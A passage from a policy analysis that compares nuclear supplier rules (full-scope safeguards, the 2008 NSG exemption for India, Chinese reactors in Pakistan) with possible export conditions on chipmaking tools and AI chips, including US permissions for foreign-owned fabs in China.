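Further rules apply only to enrichment. The supplier should seek a legally binding promise that the buyer will not enrich uranium above 20 per cent, and should try to design the plant so that it cannot exceed that level. For established technologies such as the centrifuge, suppliers should avoid sharing design and manufacturing know-how, and should sell equipment on terms that do not let the buyer copy it. People in the trade call this a "black box" sale. The buyer still learns how to operate the plant safely.

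### One plant or the whole country

Suppose a country buys a reactor from abroad and secretly builds its own centrifuge plant. If the supplier requires safeguards only on the reactor, rather than full-scope safeguards, inspectors count the reactor's fuel and correctly report that nothing is missing. They have no right to inspect the centrifuge plant, and the country has kept its agreement with the supplier as long as no imported material or technology goes there. Yet by the earlier figures for modern centrifuges, 240 machines in that plant could enrich enough uranium for a first weapon in six months.

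Imported fuel may even help a weapons programme, because a country with little uranium of its own can run its reactor on the imports and save the domestic ore for its centrifuges. Pakistan was in much the same position in the 1980s. IAEA inspectors visited the Canadian-supplied power reactor at Karachi but had no right to enter the enrichment plant at Kahuta.

Under full-scope safeguards, the same country would have to declare all its nuclear material, so the secret plant would itself be a violation. If anyone found it, the IAEA's board could declare the country in breach, and suppliers could stop deliveries to the reactor too, even though the reactor's accounts were in order. The wider rule alone did not make discovery much more likely, which is largely why governments created the Additional Protocol in 1997.

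The Zangger Committee still uses the narrower rule. In a paper for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the committee lists three conditions for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. The buyer must not divert the supplied material, or material produced with the supplied equipment, to nuclear explosives; it must accept safeguards on both; and if it re-exports them, it must require the recipient to accept safeguards too. These conditions don't cover a second plant that the buyer built by itself.

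### How full-scope safeguards became the rule

Four of the seven original suppliers wanted to require full-scope safeguards in 1975, and two more would have agreed if France had, according to a British count that Stewart found in the archives.

In August 1975 British officials devised a compromise they called "contamination". If safeguarded material passed through a facility, that facility would also come under safeguards. Inspectors would gain access to a country's own reprocessing plant, for example, if it processed imported fuel there. The scheme did not require a buyer to open its whole nuclear industry at the start, but a careful buyer could escape it by keeping imported and domestic material apart, as a country with a secret plant would do anyway.

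The Americans replied that France, once it understood the implications, might find contamination almost as unattractive as full-scope safeguards. They hoped this would push the French towards a middle course, in which only the sale of sensitive equipment and technology would trigger full-scope safeguards. France accepted neither, and the guidelines were issued without them.

Governments then adopted the rule one at a time. The United States wrote it into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, and Germany later made it national policy. In 1990 a committee of the NPT's review conference recommended that all suppliers require it. In April 1992 the group met in Warsaw and made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. A British official wrote afterwards that most members already had some form of the rule, but that its terms had varied and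 implementation had been "patchy".

According to Stewart, the suppliers agreed easily because France was joining the NPT, so every member of the group would belong to the treaty and the new condition would not disturb trade among them. The members without nuclear weapons had accepted full-scope safeguards years before, and the rule did not apply to sales to the five nuclear-weapon states, so in effect only countries outside the group would have to do anything to meet the condition.

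In 1995 the members of the NPT, including many neighbours of the countries outside the treaty, decided that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards and a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. This changed the rule's standing, because most of the countries that endorsed it were buyers. Those that had given up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection did not want India, Israel or Pakistan to get the same goods without doing either. The non-aligned states reaffirmed the 1995 decision at a preparatory meeting in 2024, according to a United Nations record.

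Later review conferences have added little. In 2010 the parties encouraged exporters only to "consider" whether a buyer had brought its safeguards obligations into force. In 2022 the chair of the relevant committee recalled the stronger language of 1995 in her own report, but the 2022 conference adopted no final document.

The 2026 conference did not adopt a final document either. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that he would not put the eight-page final draft forward because he saw no consensus. He said a very important reason was a sentence on Iran. The American delegation insisted on keeping it, and Iran would not accept it. This was the third review conference in a row to end that way, and the next is not due until 2031. The 1995 decision on supply therefore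 stands unchanged. The treaty has 191 parties (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026), and one determined objector can stop the rest from updating the decision.

### A chip version, clause by clause

The table sets out what a similar set of conditions might look like for a country that wants to buy lithography machines.

| Subject | Nuclear condition | Possible chip condition |
|---|---|---|
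| Use | No nuclear explosive device | No AI chips above a stated performance without the supplier's consent |
| Declaration | All nuclear material in the country | All fabs able to make advanced chips, with their lithography machines |
| Accounting | Uranium and plutonium, by weight | Exposures, wafers and finished AI chips |
| Inspection | By the IAEA | By an agreed body, at declared fabs and at short notice elsewhere |
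| Resale | Same assurances, and consent for sensitive items | Consent before a machine moves, and the same assurances from buyers of its AI chips |
| Breach | Suspension of supply, return of goods | No more servicing, parts or software |

The clause on use is the hardest to write, because governments have no agreed definition of dangerous AI to serve as the equivalent of a nuclear explosion. The government of a country with a fab may also not know what the customers of the fab's customers do with the chips.

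The 20 per cent limit on enrichment suggests a better approach. It applies to the plant's output, which an inspector can measure, rather than to its intended use. American export rules already rate AI chips by "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. A buyer could promise not to use the supplied machines to make chips above a given rating unless the supplier agreed. This promise would be much narrower than the nuclear one, and it would need regular revision because a developer can link many weaker chips together.

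**Declaration.** The buyer's government would list every fab on its territory that could make advanced chips, including those with domestic or second-hand machines, and say what each one makes and roughly how much. This clause would make the system full-scope. Toolmakers could check much of the declaration because they know where they installed their machines, though they know less about machines that have since changed owners.

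**Accounting.** Nuclear inspectors add up what enters a plant and subtract what leaves and what is still there. If the result is not zero, they want to know why. The equivalent for a lithography machine would compare its log with the fab's declared output:

Unexplained exposures = exposures logged − (wafers declared × exposures per wafer)

The immersion machine in the earlier example makes 1.65 million exposures a year. If a car chip needs 10 immersion exposures per wafer (an assumption, since the number depends on the process), the machine can handle 165,000 wafers a year. No fab's exposure count will exactly match its output, because engineers run test wafers and repeat exposures that went wrong. If inspectors accept an unexplained difference of 2 per cent, that leaves 33,000 exposures, enough for 330 wafers of AI chips at 100 exposures each, or about 4,300 working chips at SMIC's reported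 yield. A fab with 20 such machines could hide nearly 86,000 chips a year within the permitted error. The Colossus data centre opened with about 100,000 chips, although those were better.

Large reprocessing plants pose the same difficulty. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, up to 80 kilograms could be missing without their being able to tell, ten times what the IAEA considers enough for a first weapon. The agency compensates with cameras, seals and frequent visits. A chip inspector could also check the masks. A fab needs a complete set for each chip design, and an AI chip is many times larger than most car chips, so an inspector who could see the masks and the records of their use could identify AI chip production without relying on calculations of quantities.

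**Inspection.** Chipmakers keep their yields and recipes secret from competitors, and the designs on the masks belong to their customers. The IAEA protects commercial secrets by limiting routine visits to agreed points in a plant, and a chip inspectorate could do something similar at declared fabs.

Finding undeclared fabs would be much harder. Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces for traces of enriched uranium, but an AI chip line leaves no distinctive residue. Inspectors would have to look at inputs and outputs instead. AI processors usually need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which few firms supply, and the finished chips end up in servers that somebody can buy and take apart.

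**Resale.** The buyer would ask the supplier before moving a machine to another fab, selling it or breaking it up for parts. Parts matter because the Shenzhen team took components from old ASML machines. The nuclear rule on items made with imported equipment would also be useful for chips. Anyone who bought AI chips made on a supplied machine would have to give the same assurances as the fab, so the conditions would still apply when the chips reached a data centre.

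If a buyer breached the conditions, the supplier would stop sending engineers, parts and software. Immersion machines need maintenance so often that production would probably suffer within a year, so the buyer would rarely have to return the machine. If a supplier cut off support too often, other buyers would train their own technicians as a precaution.

### A request for machines to make car chips

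Suppose a government asks for ten immersion machines for a new fab and truthfully says the fab will make chips for cars. Elsewhere in the country, a second, undeclared fab uses older immersion machines, bought second-hand, to make AI chips by multi-patterning.

If the conditions cover only the supplied machines, the sale goes through. Inspectors visit the new fab and find that the logs match the wafers and the masks are all for car chips. The AI line carries on as before and may well grow. Suppose six older machines elsewhere in the country have been making car chips. The new fab can take over their work, and the owners can move the six machines to the AI line. At the earlier estimate of a little over 200,000 working chips per machine, that would add almost 1.3 million AI chips a year if the rest of the line could keep up. The supplier would have made this possible even though the machines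 it supplied were never used for AI chips, much as imported reactor fuel can free a country's own uranium for weapons.

A contamination clause would bring the AI line under inspection only if the line borrowed masks, spare parts or engineers from the new fab. Its managers could avoid inspection by keeping the two apart.

Under the full-scope version, the government must either declare the AI line or sign a false declaration that omits it. If it declares the line, the supplier can refuse the sale or agree on condition that inspectors cover the line too. Visits to the new fab would not expose a false declaration. The line would be discovered only if toolmakers noticed that old machines had moved, or if records of memory purchases or an intelligence agency revealed it. The supplier could then withdraw servicing from every machine in the country.

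The supplier might be reluctant to cut off the new fab, because the fab's customers are carmakers that have done nothing wrong, probably including some in the supplier's own country. A nuclear supplier that cuts off a power reactor causes similar damage, but electricity usually has other sources, whereas a carmaker can wait many months for a new supplier of a particular chip. The buyer's government would know this when deciding whether to cheat.

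An equivalent of the non-proliferation principle would be the quickest way to stop the sale. If the supplier's intelligence service had already heard of the AI line, officials could refuse without proof, even if the buyer had signed every clause. American officials can already do much the same under current rules.

In a chip version of the Americans' middle course of 1975, only EUV machines would trigger the full conditions. This would be simpler to negotiate, because the chipmakers that use EUV are few and mostly based in the United States or in allied and partner countries. For the same reason it would achieve little, since the heaviest duties would fall on the least worrying buyers, and the imaginary country with its ten immersion machines would escape them. Yet the nuclear precedent gives little support for broader conditions, because immersion machines resemble the goods on the dual-use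 list, whose buyers do not have to accept full-scope safeguards.

### What AI governance writers have proposed

Several writers have sketched systems of this kind, though most attach their conditions to chips and say less about the machines that make them. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 paper by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a group of states with three commitments. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The second commitment gives buyers a reason to want to join, which the six clauses above do not.

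Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper *Four Institutions for Governing and Developing Frontier AI* proposes the closest equivalent to full-scope safeguards. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar a country from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified that country's rules for frontier AI. The condition therefore covers the country's whole frontier AI industry, wherever the particular chips go. It would also solve the problem of the use clause, at least in principle, because a buyer would promise to keep a certified set of rules rather than define dangerous AI in a contract.

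*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes a "pause button" that would let governments halt dangerous training runs. It combines technical limits built into chips, such as a tamper-proof cap on computation, with tracking of chips and components through the supply chain and with licences and caps on production. A built-in limit would somewhat reduce inspectors' work. But a government that ran a secret fab could leave the limit out of its own chips, so this approach still depends on knowing where the fabs are.

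In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper on verifying rules for large training runs, Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips to check that the owner had reported its training honestly. This works only if inspectors know about nearly all the chips, so Shavit also proposes monitoring the supply chain. Chip accounting at the fab would serve that purpose.

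The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, drafted a treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and verify the limits by tracking chips and checking how their owners used them. The institute believes this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concedes that the political will does not yet exist.

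### No treaty and no inspectors

The nuclear suppliers could state their safeguards condition in one sentence because the inspection system it relied on already existed. By 1992 the IAEA had three decades of experience with inspections, and most buyers had joined the NPT and signed the agreements that the suppliers now required. A serious objection to any chip version, and the main one, is that there is no body to inspect buyers of chipmaking tools and no treaty that defines what those buyers would be promising.

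Defenders of the idea can answer that nuclear safeguards began in the same way. In the 1950s the United States sold reactors under bilateral agreements that gave American officials the right to inspect them. The IAEA took over many of those inspections in the 1960s, at first plant by plant, and the NPT took effect only in 1970. The guidelines still provide for bilateral verification, which supplier and buyer are to set up themselves if the IAEA cannot do the job. Suppliers of chipmaking tools could likewise start with their own conditions and hand them to an international body later.

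The early record of supply conditions is mixed. Canada and the United States had bilateral terms with India before 1974, but these did not prevent India's nuclear test that year. Each supplier also negotiated its own terms, so a buyer could look for the supplier with the weakest conditions.

A second reply is that the toolmakers' engineers already work in the fabs and would notice if a car-chip fab began to print something else. But they see only their own company's machines, and their employer wants to sell more of them. Buyers would also restrict the engineers' access if they saw them as inspectors. It would be safer to have the engineers do only maintenance and the machine send a sealed log to a third party, though buyers would still need persuading.

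American practice offers a modest precedent. BIS officials carry out end-use checks abroad, visiting buyers to see whether goods are where they should be. Under a policy from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin restricting the company concerned, and after a further 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. The policy doesn't depend on a treaty or an inspectorate. The threat of losing American supplies was enough to get Chinese officials to allow some visits they had long delayed. These checks confirm the location and apparent use of particular goods, but they reveal nothing about fabs that BIS doesn't already know about.

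These replies make a reasonable case for conditions on the supplied machines: a promise about use, access to the logs, consent before a machine is moved, and an end to servicing if the buyer cheats. A single government could impose all of these through its licences. The replies make a much weaker case for full-scope conditions, which would require a country to reveal its whole advanced chip industry, including the parts that supply its armed forces. Non-nuclear-weapon states accepted something comparable because their neighbours did too and because the treaty promised them nuclear technology in return, whereas a toolmaking country can offer only the machines.

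A supplier could still ask for a full declaration, even with no means of checking it. This would have some value, since catching a government in a false declaration would give suppliers an agreed reason to stop servicing its tools. But the decision to sell would rest mainly on the supplier's own judgement of the buyer, as it does under the non-proliferation principle, and that judgement would depend on the quality of the supplier's intelligence.

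## Exemptions: the 2008 decision on India and its chip parallels

The full-scope condition closed most of the nuclear market to India, Israel and Pakistan, the three countries that never joined the NPT. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 members, reopened the market to India alone. India had not met the condition and did not intend to, so its case is the closest precedent for excusing one buyer from a supplier rule.

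### What the group decided

The decision, published in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), allows members to sell trigger-list items to India for peaceful purposes even though India keeps some of its nuclear plants closed to inspectors. The items may go only to civil plants under IAEA safeguards. For dual-use goods, the decision sets aside two factors that normally count against a buyer: being outside the NPT and having uninspected nuclear plants. The other guidelines still apply, including the ban on explosive use and the conditions on resale.

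The members noted seven steps that India had taken voluntarily:

- separating its civil nuclear plants from its military ones in stages, and declaring the civil plants to the IAEA
- negotiating a safeguards agreement for those plants, which the IAEA's board approved on 1 August 2008
- promising to sign an Additional Protocol for them
- keeping enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it
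- setting up effective export controls
- bringing its control lists into line with the group's and promising to follow the guidelines
- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests, and working towards a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons

India chose which plants to call civil. It could keep making plutonium for weapons in the others.

The reporting duties fall on the suppliers. At each annual meeting, members tell one another which trigger-list exports to India they have approved, and the group invites them to share details of their agreements with India. The chair consults India about changes to the guidelines. If any member thinks something has gone wrong, the whole group meets and follows its usual procedure for a breach. Squassoni (2008) notes in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* that the decision does not include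 a regular review of India's own conduct, though one was rumoured to be under discussion. The group says its members have met their reporting and consultation duties at every regular meeting since the decision.

### How 45 governments came to agree

The exemption originated in a joint statement that President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, issued on 18 July 2005. As the U.S. Senate (2006) recorded, the statement committed both leaders to restoring civil nuclear trade between India and the rest of the world. To do this, Bush had to change American law and persuade the other suppliers. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed him to waive some domestic restrictions, but only if the Nuclear Suppliers Group first agreed by consensus to permit the trade.

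According to the Arms Control Association (2006), a Washington organisation that campaigns for stricter non-proliferation rules, American diplomats circulated a draft exemption before a meeting in March 2006, but members apparently did not discuss its text there. Early drafts explicitly tied supply to India's good conduct. By August 2008 the Americans had dropped that link, as the Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted.

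At a meeting on 22 August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected that the exemption would undermine the NPT. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reports that almost half the members proposed a total of about 50 amendments. The six governments wanted nuclear trade to stop if India tested another weapon, and a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology. India opposed both and insisted on a "clean" exemption.

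The members met again in Vienna on 4 September. The next day India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, published a short declaration, the *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008). It repeated India's moratorium on testing, its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and its promise not to spread sensitive technology. None of this was new, but a European diplomat told the Indian journalist Siddharth Varadarajan that the declaration was the turning point. Varadarajan's *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* gives the most detailed account of the bargaining that followed.

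India did not want Mukherjee's statement to be part of the decision, so the negotiators settled on a passing reference, and the policy rests on India's commitments "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008". Argentina and Brazil then secured the words "without prejudice to national positions", because they did not accept that limiting enrichment technology was a non-proliferation measure. Indian officials believed this phrase weakened the link between India's promises and the exemption. On enrichment and reprocessing, the text only refers to the existing guidelines, which then asked suppliers to "exercise restraint". The objectors also received private assurances that no member then intended to sell India such technology.

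Late on 5 September, only Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and China had still not agreed. A senior Indian official told Varadarajan that these governments were a problem as a group, but none of them "wanted to be the last man standing". American and Indian officials therefore approached each government separately. China gave way first and New Zealand last. A diplomat from another reluctant country described pressure "at the highest levels".

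Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had the same formal veto that France had used in 1975. France could hold out because an agreement without a major exporter would have been useless. The other three sold little nuclear equipment, so they could influence the outcome only by blocking an exemption that the United States strongly wanted. A consensus rule therefore protects a condition of supply only if some member is willing to accept the diplomatic consequences of defending it.

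The objectors recorded their own interpretations instead. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested a weapon, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. The decision contains no such provision. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* points out that, because the group acts by consensus, a single member could block a decision to end the trade. Any government could still stop its own exports.

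### Arguments for and against the exemption

Supporters thought the old policy could achieve little more. India had built and tested nuclear weapons despite restrictions in place since 1974, so they saw little chance that it would ever open all its plants to inspection. An exemption would at least bring more of them under inspection. India's plan promised safeguards on at least eight more power reactors by 2014. It would also commit a country with an advanced nuclear industry to the suppliers' export rules. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, called the decision a "very big step forward" for non-proliferation. Supporters had other motives too. India needed electricity, foreign companies wanted to sell it reactors, and Washington wanted a strategic partner.

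Daryl Kimball, who directed the Arms Control Association, thought the decision was a disaster. Kimball (2008) argued that access to nuclear trade was supposed to be a benefit for countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that India would now receive it without giving them up. India had accepted no legal duty to disarm, had not signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, and had broken earlier promises about peaceful use. WILPF added that a group of 45 countries had set aside a rule that the NPT's much larger membership had endorsed in 1995.

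The two sides mainly disagreed about whose behaviour the condition was meant to affect. If it was meant to change India's, 34 years of restrictions had achieved little. Kimball and WILPF were more concerned with the countries that had already accepted full inspection, and with any that might later reconsider. Those countries had less reason to accept inspection if suppliers would waive the condition for a large enough customer.

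Both critics also warned that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. By a rough calculation, importing fuel for eight typical Indian heavy-water reactors would free about 250 tonnes of natural uranium a year. Each reactor produces about 750 megawatts of heat, or 219,000 megawatt-days a year if it runs 80 per cent of the time. It gets roughly 7,000 megawatt-days from each tonne of natural uranium, so it uses about 31 tonnes a year.

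To make plutonium suitable for weapons, an operator removes the fuel early, after about 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne. Run this way, one uninspected power reactor of the same size would use 219 tonnes of uranium a year and produce nearly 200 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 24 weapons at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. The freed uranium could support a large expansion in weapons plutonium production, but only if India used a power reactor for this and could handle seven times as much spent fuel from it.

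India's existing weapons programme needed much less uranium. Dhruva, its main reactor for weapons plutonium, has a heat output of 100 megawatts and would use about 29 tonnes a year on the same assumptions. India could free up that much without imports by running its power reactors less, but in 2008 a uranium shortage was already limiting them to about half their capacity. The imports mainly meant that India did not have to choose between generating electricity and making weapons.

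### Results in India

India kept its promise on inspections. By the end of 2014 it had placed the eight extra reactors under safeguards, bringing the total to 14, and its Additional Protocol had taken effect. Inspectors can now confirm that imported fuel stays in those plants, but they learn nothing about the reactors India kept outside safeguards, which is why the Arms Control Association had predicted that the protocol would be largely symbolic. India has not tested a weapon since 1998, so how the group's members would respond to a test remains unknown.

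Uranium arrived quickly from Russia, France and Kazakhstan, and later from Canada. Britain had refused all licences for trigger-list exports to India, but in November 2008, two months after the decision, it began to judge each application separately, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 29th November 2010* (2010), a record of British parliamentary business. Reactor sales have gone less well, and no American or French company has completed a power reactor in India since the exemption.

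Squassoni expected Australia and Japan to keep their own stricter policies, and they did for some years before giving way. Japan's agreement with India took effect in 2017. Australia signed one in 2014 and brought it into force in 2015, but Australia and India did not settle the administrative arrangements for uranium exports until 9 July 2026 (Dutta 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). The exemption did not oblige any member to sell, but once the group stopped applying its common condition to India, each government that still held to it was giving up business and Indian goodwill.

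The effect on weapons is harder to establish. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 nuclear warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025. Critics had feared such an increase, but Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to 170 over the same years without a comparable exemption. There is no good public evidence that India has run its uninspected power reactors to make weapons plutonium. The imports gave India more capacity to expand its arsenal, but it is unknown how much of that capacity India used.

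In 2011 the members narrowed one part of the exemption by adopting criteria for enrichment and reprocessing that require the buyer to belong to the NPT. The criteria do not name India, but The Hindu reported that year that they would exclude states such as India. In 2008 the Americans had used the prospect of such a rule to persuade other governments to accept the exemption without a ban. The objectors therefore got part of what they had wanted three years later.

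### India's membership bid

India had promised to follow the guidelines but had no vote on them. The United States announced in November 2010 that it would support full membership for India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. The members discussed the subject in Seoul that June but reached no agreement.

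China led the opposition to India's membership and argued that a new member should belong to the NPT. The group's criteria list membership of the NPT or an equivalent agreement among the "factors" that governments should consider, along with the ability to supply controlled goods and effective export laws. India's supporters see these as points to weigh rather than requirements, and note that France helped to found the group while refusing to sign the treaty. In late 2016 the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, circulated a draft with nine commitments that any applicant outside the treaty could make, but the members did not adopt it. In May 2026 the group still had 48 members, and India was not among them.

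This result weakens the claim that the exemption would bring a responsible exporter into the system. India does apply the suppliers' rules at home, but it said it was already a careful exporter before 2008, so its practices may have changed little. Full membership would have a drawback for existing members, because India could then veto any restriction on trade with itself. It could also block Pakistan's application.

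### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan received no exemption but still got reactors from China. When China joined the group in 2004, it could complete earlier deals because the full-scope condition covers only agreements a country makes after accepting the guidelines. Other members understood those deals to cover a second Chinese reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and continued support for the plants already there.

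In 2010, plans for a third and fourth reactor at Chashma became public. China maintained that a 2003 cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered them, but neither country has published its text. The United States disagreed, but the group has no court to settle the dispute, and China could block any joint response. The two reactors started up in 2016 and 2017. Two much larger Chinese reactors followed near Karachi in 2021 and 2022, and work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024. All of these plants are under IAEA safeguards, although Pakistan's weapons programme is not.

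China's claimed agreement with Pakistan is older than the American offer to India, so the dates do not fully support the common criticism that the Chinese sales were a consequence of the Indian exemption. The exemption probably did make it harder for other governments to object to the sales. China had told the Vienna meeting that it wanted a "balance" between non-proliferation and wider access to nuclear energy, and governments that had just exempted one country outside the treaty had a weak case for refusing its rival. The Indian arrangement is better documented than the Chinese one. It has a public text and a list of eligible plants, and the suppliers report what they sell. The Chinese agreement is unpublished, and China decides for itself how far it extends.

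### American permissions for foreign-owned fabs in China

Export controls on chipmaking tools have a similar exception. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean makers of memory chips, have fabs in China, as does TSMC. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of tools to advanced Chinese fabs. The limits would also have applied to foreign-owned fabs, but Washington did not want to cripple allied companies, so it waived the restrictions for them.

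In October 2023 the United States made the Korean firms' waivers more secure through the validated end-user programme, a scheme from 2007 that lets approved buyers in China and India receive listed goods without separate licences. The rule in the Federal Register (2023) allowed Samsung's fab in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi to receive nearly all the US-controlled items they needed to make memory chips. The main exception was EUV equipment and its specialised parts, software and technology.

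The companies accepted duties in return. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023), a validated end user must use the goods only for civil purposes, get American approval of its customers in advance, protect the technology, keep records and submit to reviews. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who qualifies.

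The Trump administration ended the arrangement two years later. On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was closing a "Biden-era loophole". Under its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Korean companies lost their status on 31 December, including for a fab in Dalian that SK Hynix had agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. BIS gave no reason in the rule beyond the committee's decision and did not have to seek public comment. It estimated that the rule would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year. A few days after the announcement, Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC's fab in Nanjing had lost its status too. The fab made chips of the 16-nanometre generation and older, and brought in about 2.4 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, according to heise's *Fab in China*. TSMC had warned its investors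 that the permission could end at any time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change partly on grounds of fairness. Its *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) stresses that no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. It also says BIS intended to license what the foreign-owned fabs needed to keep running, but not tools that would expand their capacity or upgrade their technology.

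The three companies received annual licences for 2026 before the old permissions ran out. Jin and Lee (2025) reported in *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* that TSMC's licence covers all its suppliers, so they do not need to apply one by one. The new licences limit how much the companies may import.

A dispute over the Dalian fab has since shown how hard it is to apply the distinction between running a fab and improving it. According to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report from November, SK Hynix wants American tools to fill empty space at Dalian and make more advanced storage chips there. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York State, and argues that extra production in Dalian would help pay for them. At the time of the report, Jeffrey Kessler,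 the official in charge of export controls, was holding to the policy against expansion, but his department had neither approved nor formally refused the licences. The two sides were also still negotiating the licence that would keep Dalian running in 2027.

This uncertainty changes what the companies buy. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that Samsung and SK Hynix are increasing their spending on equipment for their Chinese storage-chip plants through 2027, and upgrading existing lines while future access to Western tools becomes less predictable. They have also been quietly testing Chinese tools, which cost 20 to 30 per cent less than Western ones, in case Washington tightens its rules on exports and maintenance, according to the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). If the tests succeed, Chinese toolmakers will gain two of the world's most demanding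 customers, contrary to the purpose of the controls.

### How close the parallel is

| | India since 2008 | Foreign-owned fabs, 2023–2025 | The same fabs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the exemption | All members of the group | A US government committee | The US Commerce Department |
| Who receives it | A country outside the NPT | Allied companies in a restricted country | Allied companies in a restricted country |
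| What it covers | Civil plants under safeguards | Named fabs, with no EUV machines | Named fabs, in limited quantities |
| Duration | No end date | No end date, but revocable | One year |
| How it ends | By consensus, or one supplier at a time | By a decision in Washington | By expiry |

In both cases the suppliers kept the general rule but exempted particular places, provided that the goods stayed there and served civil purposes. The India exemption annoyed countries that had kept to the rule by giving up nuclear weapons, and the chip exemption annoyed American companies without validated status. In each case a government weighed the danger against unrelated benefits, such as a partnership with India or a factory in New York.

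The main difference is who benefits. India itself had refused the condition, and the exemption helped its nuclear industry as a whole. The American permissions help Korean and Taiwanese companies, whose governments are friendly to the United States, and China gains only indirectly, through jobs, skills and a local supply of chips. No supplier government has proposed an exact chip equivalent of the Indian decision, which would let Chinese companies buy advanced tools for a list of civil fabs while other fabs went on making chips for the armed forces without inspection.

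The risk of diversion therefore differs too. Suppliers to India had to worry that the Indian government would use its own resources for weapons. Samsung has no motive to help a Chinese weapons programme, but its employees could take knowledge to Chinese rivals, or the Chinese state could one day seize the fab. That would be less alarming than the seizure of a uranium stock, because the fab would lose its foreign engineers and spare parts. Freed resources are also a smaller problem. If the Xi'an fab closed, Chinese customers could import the same memory chips from South Korea, so the fab frees few Chinese machines for other work.

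The Indian exemption is so hard to withdraw collectively that India has little reason to fear losing it as long as one supplier remains friendly. The American permissions have the opposite fault, because companies cannot plan around permissions that are so easily withdrawn. A fab takes years to pay for itself, and the Korean firms had about four months' notice in 2025. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington risks imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it is trying to attract.

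### What an exemption clause would need

A supplier group for chipmaking tools would almost certainly need exemptions, since its members' own companies have fabs in the country they most want to restrict. The group should settle the terms for exemptions before anyone applies. The 2008 decision names India and sets no standard that Israel or Pakistan could try to meet, so it looks like a favour to a large country. General criteria, like those Grossi drafted for membership, would at least give other applicants something to work towards.

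An expiry date would matter more than any other provision. Under a consensus rule, an exemption with no end date continues until every member agrees to stop it. If it instead lapsed after five years unless every member agreed to renew it, any government with doubts could end it by refusing to renew. That could go too far, because one small member could shut down a working fab. The distinction BIS made in 2025 offers a way to avoid this. Expiry could stop the supply of new machines and upgrades, while parts and maintenance continue for machines already in place unless the buyer has broken its promises.

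An exemption should state those promises and the penalty for breaking them. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group mentioned India's moratorium on nuclear testing only as background, then disagreed in public about what would happen if India tested. American law requires exports to stop after a test unless the president intervenes, but Squassoni warned that other suppliers could carry on and take the business. A chip exemption might state that all members will stop servicing a fab if its owner moves a machine without consent or refuses access to its logs.

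The exemption should also take account of what the buyer keeps outside it. The suppliers could have asked India to limit production of weapons material in its uninspected plants, which would have answered the argument about freed uranium, though India would probably have refused. Similarly, a government that wants ten new chipmaking machines for car chips could declare the older machines being replaced and agree to scrap them or keep them under inspection.

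Finally, members should register their existing contracts when they join, listing the type and number of machines and a closing date. Without such a record, a member can use an allowance for old business to justify new sales for twenty years, as China did with its reactors in Pakistan, and the other suppliers have no document with which to contest it.

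## Supplier discipline: undercutting, consensus and American pressure on allies

A government that refuses to sell a machine loses the business even if the buyer then gets the machine from another supplier. Diplomats call such a sale undercutting. Exemptions and old contracts make undercutting easier to excuse, but suppliers are tempted to do it under any set of rules.

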